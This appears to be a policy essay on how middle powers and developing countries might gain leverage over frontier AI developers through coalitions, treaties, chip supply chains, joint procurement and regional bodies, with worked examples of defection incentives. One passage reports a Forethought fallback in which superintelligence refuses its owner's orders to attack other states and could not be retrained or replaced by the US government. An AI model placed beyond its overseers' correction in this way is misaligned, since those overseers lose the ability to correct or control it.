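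Recordings of people speaking Hausa or Quechua are harder to replace, because only speakers of those languages can make them. But a developer that can't get them loses little, because most of the people who would benefit from a better product don't pay. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) reports that the African Union claims sovereignty over African data to prevent "digital colonialism". The Union has not yet used that claim to get developers to accept a price or a condition for using the data.

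Powerful states can't get developing countries' UN votes from anyone else, and they do pay for some of them. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that American aid to a developing country rose by an average of 59% while it held a rotating seat on the Security Council. But that aid went to individual countries on a fifteen-member council. A General Assembly majority on AI is worth less to the home states because they can ignore the Assembly's resolutions. No well-known deal has exchanged UN votes for access to AI models.

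### The strongest input is in rich countries

Frontier developers would find chips the hardest input to replace. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) traces the supply chain from the Dutch company ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, through TSMC in Taiwan to a few Korean and American makers of high-speed memory. A buyer who loses any one of these can't make up for it with more of the others.

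Winter-Levy and his co-authors think a position in this chain is valuable in almost every future they consider, and most valuable in those where AI is the greatest threat to middle powers. Writing in the Economist after the June 2026 shutdown, the investor Judith Dada sketched a coalition built on such positions. In guywj's summary, her list consists of Dutch lithography, Korean memory, Japanese equipment, Canadian and Norwegian energy, German industrial data and British expertise, with no developing country included.

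Malaysia could have a small place in a chip coalition, since it handles about 13% of the world's chip testing and packaging. But customers could move much of that work to Vietnam or the Philippines within a few years, whereas no other company makes machines equivalent to ASML's best. Most developing countries would therefore join as junior partners, and how much they gained would depend on why the richer members wanted them to join.

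### A treaty to stop superintelligence without the superpowers

By January 2026, two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, had proposed that middle powers band together to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Their companion paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, argues that a middle power can neither win a race to superintelligence nor stop it alone. It could only ally with one superpower and hope for a good outcome, a strategy the paper calls "Vassal's Wager".

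The proposed treaty could begin without American or Chinese consent. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of AI services from them. If a state continued dangerous research, members would jointly increase the penalties, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases they could claim a right of self-defence. As membership grew, so would the disadvantages of staying out. Eventually one superpower might join, which would put the other under heavy pressure to follow.

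The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population. Based on rounded 2025 figures, rich countries could not meet both conditions unless poorer countries also joined.

| Members | World GDP | World population | Would it start? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| African Union | 2% | 19% | No |
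| Both groups together | 32% | 28% | Yes |
| EU and India | 21% | 23% | Yes |

This gives populous developing countries real influence over whether the treaty starts. They would have much less afterwards, when the pressure would come mainly from the countries that make chip equipment. Joining could also have serious drawbacks for them. Under the import restrictions, a Kenyan ministry might have to give up the American and Chinese AI services it uses, long before the treaty made anyone safer. The treaty aims to constrain the states that are ahead and would do little to narrow the gap or share the benefits.

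MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so developing countries would give up less. But they would have little say, because the two leaders wouldn't need their votes or populations to start the coalition.

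### Trading support for access

An undated plan from Forethought, a research organisation, relies on exchange more than punishment. It assumes that American companies will probably build superintelligence and that the United States needs other countries' help to stay ahead of China. The plan recommends that middle powers give that help and insist on continued access to frontier AI in return. They could host data centres, use American models so heavily that cutting these countries off would be expensive, buy shares in the developers and support American foreign policy.

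The plan also needs middle powers to threaten to turn to China if Washington refuses them access. In the most extreme version, they would send chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States. Forethought admits that this is far outside what governments are currently willing to discuss.

If middle powers fell behind anyway, their fallback would be to demand that superintelligence be designed to refuse to help its owner attack other states or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still grow rich under this restriction. Forethought acknowledges that the restriction would be secure only if the US government could never retrain or replace the AI. The US government would have to hand over much of its power to the AI, and other governments would have trouble checking that it had done so.

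Forethought wrote the plan with Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan in mind. A poorer state can follow parts of it, since it has users and diplomatic support to offer and can turn to Chinese open-weight models without sending anyone chips. But it has no lithography machines to redirect and little money to invest in developers. It might gain more from the fallback, an AI that refuses to attack any country, than from the trade. Such an AI would protect Kenya as well as Japan, while a guarantee of access would cover only the states that had bargained for it.

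### Buying together

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (8 September 2026) recommends "modular sovereignty", in which a country keeps control over the layers of AI that matter most to it, shares the layers that need large scale, and relies on others for the rest. Europe, Japan and South Korea would pool training runs, compute, testing and some data, and build their own applications on top. They would focus on robots and other AI for settings such as hospitals, power grids and ports, where buyers care about who controls a system as well as its price.

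Public purchasing would pay for much of this. EU authorities buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, compared with the €10 billion of public money behind the EU's planned AI "gigafactories". Brookings proposes that governments commit a fixed share of their purchases in chosen categories and open their tenders to one another's companies. Companies could then borrow against guaranteed orders, as Airbus did. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that spent years on standards but produced no serious competitor to American providers, because it had little capital and no one responsible for a product.

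Brookings names India as the only developing country that might join later, but its principle of "contribution for access" is open to more countries. Members would earn rights to shared infrastructure by providing money, technology, energy, data, purchasing commitments or market access, and a poorer state could offer several of these. Such a state might find government purchasing easier to use than Europe would. Brookings notes that a World Trade Organization agreement on government procurement limits discrimination against foreign suppliers, but it binds only the WTO members that have joined it, and Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria have not.

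A coalition of rich states may also want poorer members for its reputation. The Jakarta Post's *The promise of a middle power alliance* (2026) argues that any such coalition's legitimacy depends on whether it supports the world's most vulnerable economies. Poorer states that make this argument are more likely to win aid than votes on how the coalition is run.

### The defection problem

All three plans have to survive attempts to split their members. In a hypothetical case, ten states demand a concession from the leading AI power, such as guaranteed access to its best models. Each state would gain 5 from the concession, perhaps in billions of dollars, and granting it would cost the leader 50. The leader can persuade any member to leave by offering it something worth 8, such as chips, early access or a lower tariff, which is more than the 5 it would gain by staying.

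| Members needed to force the concession | Members the leader must buy off | Total cost of the bribes | Leader's cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 8 | Bribe |
| 7 | 4 | 32 | Bribe |
| 4 | 7 | 56 | Concede, at a cost of 50 |

If the coalition needs all ten members, the leader can break it with one bribe of 8. If seven are enough, the leader has to bribe four members so that only six remain. The leader will concede only when the coalition needs so few members that the bribes would cost more than the concession.

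The number of members a coalition needs depends on how much each can hurt the leader. Conceding is worthwhile for the leader only if the members who stay can inflict a total loss of more than 50. That takes all ten members if each can inflict a loss of 5.5, but only four if each can inflict 13. A coalition of weak states therefore needs nearly every member to make its threat, so the leader can break it by persuading only a few to leave.

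The leader may also have to pay more for each defector. Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) argues that free-riding does real harm to a state in a network of complementary strengths, because a state that leaves loses what only its partners can supply. If each member that left lost a further 5 in shared compute or data, the leader would have to pay it 13 instead of 8. Breaking the coalition that needs seven members would then cost the leader 52, and it would do better to concede. Brookings proposes a rule of this kind, under which members would keep their access to subsidised compute and partners' tenders only while they continued to contribute. The rule wouldn't save a coalition that needed all ten members, because the leader could still break it by paying one of them 13.

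A smaller bribe can work if a state thinks the coalition will fail anyway. That state doesn't expect to receive its 5, so a bribe of 1 might be enough. The leader can also use threats, and a tariff threat that works costs it almost nothing.

### How a home state can pick members off

The United States can already make separate offers to individual countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that Washington can restore access to models selectively, and so reward countries that align with it. Letting one more friendly government use an existing model as an inducement costs very little. According to NYU DRI's *The Sovereignty Trap and Other Lessons*, the American AI export programme also has a track for countries that bring their own requests, and would match them with suitable American companies.

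The offers could come with pressure. Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August 2026, telling governments that they can't combine Pax Silica with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. The obvious target was China's new AI organisation, which Kazakhstan had joined in addition to signing Pax Silica. But the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers unconnected to China. Reuters couldn't establish whether the letter would be sent.

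Some countries benefit from not committing to one side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) describes how South Korea, Singapore and India hedge between the great powers and align with them selectively. A state that expects good offers from both sides has less reason to commit to a coalition.

However, a government that accepts a bribe of model access to leave the coalition has to trust that the access will last. If it doesn't, the government has already lost the partners who might have helped it complain. After the June 2026 shutdown, a careful government should value such a promise at well below 8.

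### Is Leicht right that coalitions reward defectors?

Leicht made this objection to the superintelligence treaty on 22 January 2026. He praises its honesty about what it would take to influence American developers from abroad, but calls it an all-in strategy with "great rewards for defection". The treaty's members would also have very different political interests.

The 20% thresholds answer only part of this. They let the treaty start without any particular country, but to hurt a superpower, the coalition needs the few states that hold irreplaceable parts of the chip supply chain. If the Netherlands left, more members from Africa or Latin America couldn't make up for losing ASML. These few states are therefore like members of the coalition that needs all ten, and Washington would offer the most to win them back.

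Leicht's objection is weaker against smaller demands. Stopping superintelligence would require a home state to give up something it considers vital, so it would offer almost any bribe to avoid that. Giving notice before cutting off a hospital's AI service is a much smaller concession, and the home state might not think it worth splitting a coalition to avoid.

Historians and foreign-policy analysts are also sceptical of middle-power alliances, for reasons unrelated to AI. *The Chances for a “Middle Powers” Strategic Alignment Don’t Look Good* (Dye, 2026) argues that middle powers lack the shared ideology to sustain a deep alliance. Atlantic Council's *Don’t fall for the middle-power mirage* points out that Washington used to bring them together. Narrow agreements need less common ground, and Quincy Institute's *Workarounding While the International Order Fractures* compiles a database of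 agreements through which middle powers cooperate without the great powers.

Leicht sees promise in joint action but doubts it will happen, according to Reed's account of their June interview. As a fallback, he suggests that each country ask what will stay scarce if intelligence becomes abundant, and build up its own supply. He concedes that the United States would still have more leverage.

### Would the African Union or ASEAN hold together?

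Regional bodies have an advantage over new coalitions because their members already meet, share staff and expect to deal with one another for decades. A government that breaks an agreement with its neighbours on AI may get worse terms from them in later talks about ports or migration.

ASEAN, the association of eleven Southeast Asian states, works by consensus, so one member can block a common position. The African Union also prefers consensus, but its heads of state can fall back on a two-thirds majority. An outsider would then have to win over 19 of the 55 members to stop a decision, rather than just one. Members can still fail to carry out a text after it is adopted.

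Both groups are easier to split because their members' economies are unequal in size. Indonesia accounts for over a third of ASEAN's economy, and Africa's five largest economies account for about half of the continent's. A developer that stayed on good terms with those few countries could tolerate the others' disapproval.

The high tariffs that the United States announced in April 2025 tested ASEAN's ability to act together. ASEAN's economic ministers promised not to retaliate, and members then negotiated separately with Washington. Malaysia accepted a duty to consult the United States before signing certain digital trade agreements, which could complicate ASEAN's own plans. Hew, in *Small States, Big Stakes*, argues that rivalry between the United States and China is making it harder for the region to act together, and that ASEAN needs deeper integration and stronger institutions to keep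 doing so.

ASEAN's members have been negotiating a Digital Economy Framework Agreement for a region of 700 million people. Digital Watch's *Shaping the Future AI Strategies for Jobs and Economic Development* reports that the official Satvinder Singh described the agreement as legally binding and expected to benefit the least-developed members most. When a binding agreement opens markets, a government that leaves risks losing access to them.

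So far neither group relies on punishment. Turobov and colleagues analysed 327 documents on AI from four international forums, including 85 from ASEAN and 99 from the African Union, and found that the forums encourage compliance by building members' skills and using peer support, not by imposing sanctions. This approach suits governments that want to follow a rule but lack staff, though it would do little to stop a member from breaking the rule if it received a better offer.

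### Pooling rules and purchases

Regional groups can gain more by sharing regulatory work than by threatening to withhold their markets. The EU AI Office's compliance and safety teams together have 72 staff. If the African Union's 55 members split the bill equally, an office of that size would cost each of them less than two salaries. Its staff could read developers' reports, test models in African languages and advise national regulators, who would keep the power to fine.

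Common rules also lower compliance costs for local firms. Louisa Tomar, who works on the digital economy at the Center for International Private Enterprise, argues in Diplomatic Courier that regional rules give companies larger, more predictable markets. A Ghanaian start-up that had to prepare a single compliance file for West Africa, instead of one for each of fifteen countries, could spend the savings on its product.

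Shared taxes are harder to maintain under foreign pressure. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing taxes on the tokens that AI models process, acknowledges that the United States or China could force a small country to drop such a tax. It recommends that coalitions adopt the tax together, and cites the EU's success in passing the GDPR and the AI Act despite American opposition. The EU example overstates what other regions could do, because the EU has a single trade policy. Washington can't easily offer Belgium a lower tariff than Spain, but it can make separate offers to Kenya and Nigeria.

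Joint purchasing is less exposed. Latin American and Caribbean governments have bought vaccines together through a regional health agency since the late 1970s, and they could buy AI services in a similar way. Suppose ten governments each spend $20 million a year on AI and want a five-year contract that includes tests in local languages, data in a portable format and six months' notice before any cut-off. The developer earns a 10% profit on sales, before a one-time cost of $15 million to meet those terms. One government's contract would earn it $10 million, less than that cost, so it would refuse the terms. All ten contracts would earn it $100 million, or $85 million after the cost.

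This group would also survive defections. Any two members bring in $20 million of profit, enough to cover the $15 million, so an outsider would have to buy off nine of the ten to make the terms unprofitable. Each member gets a better service from the day the contract starts and would lose it by leaving, whereas members of a coalition that withholds minerals or users bear losses before they see any gain. An order from the home state could still override the contract, but portable data would make it easier for the ten governments to move to another model.
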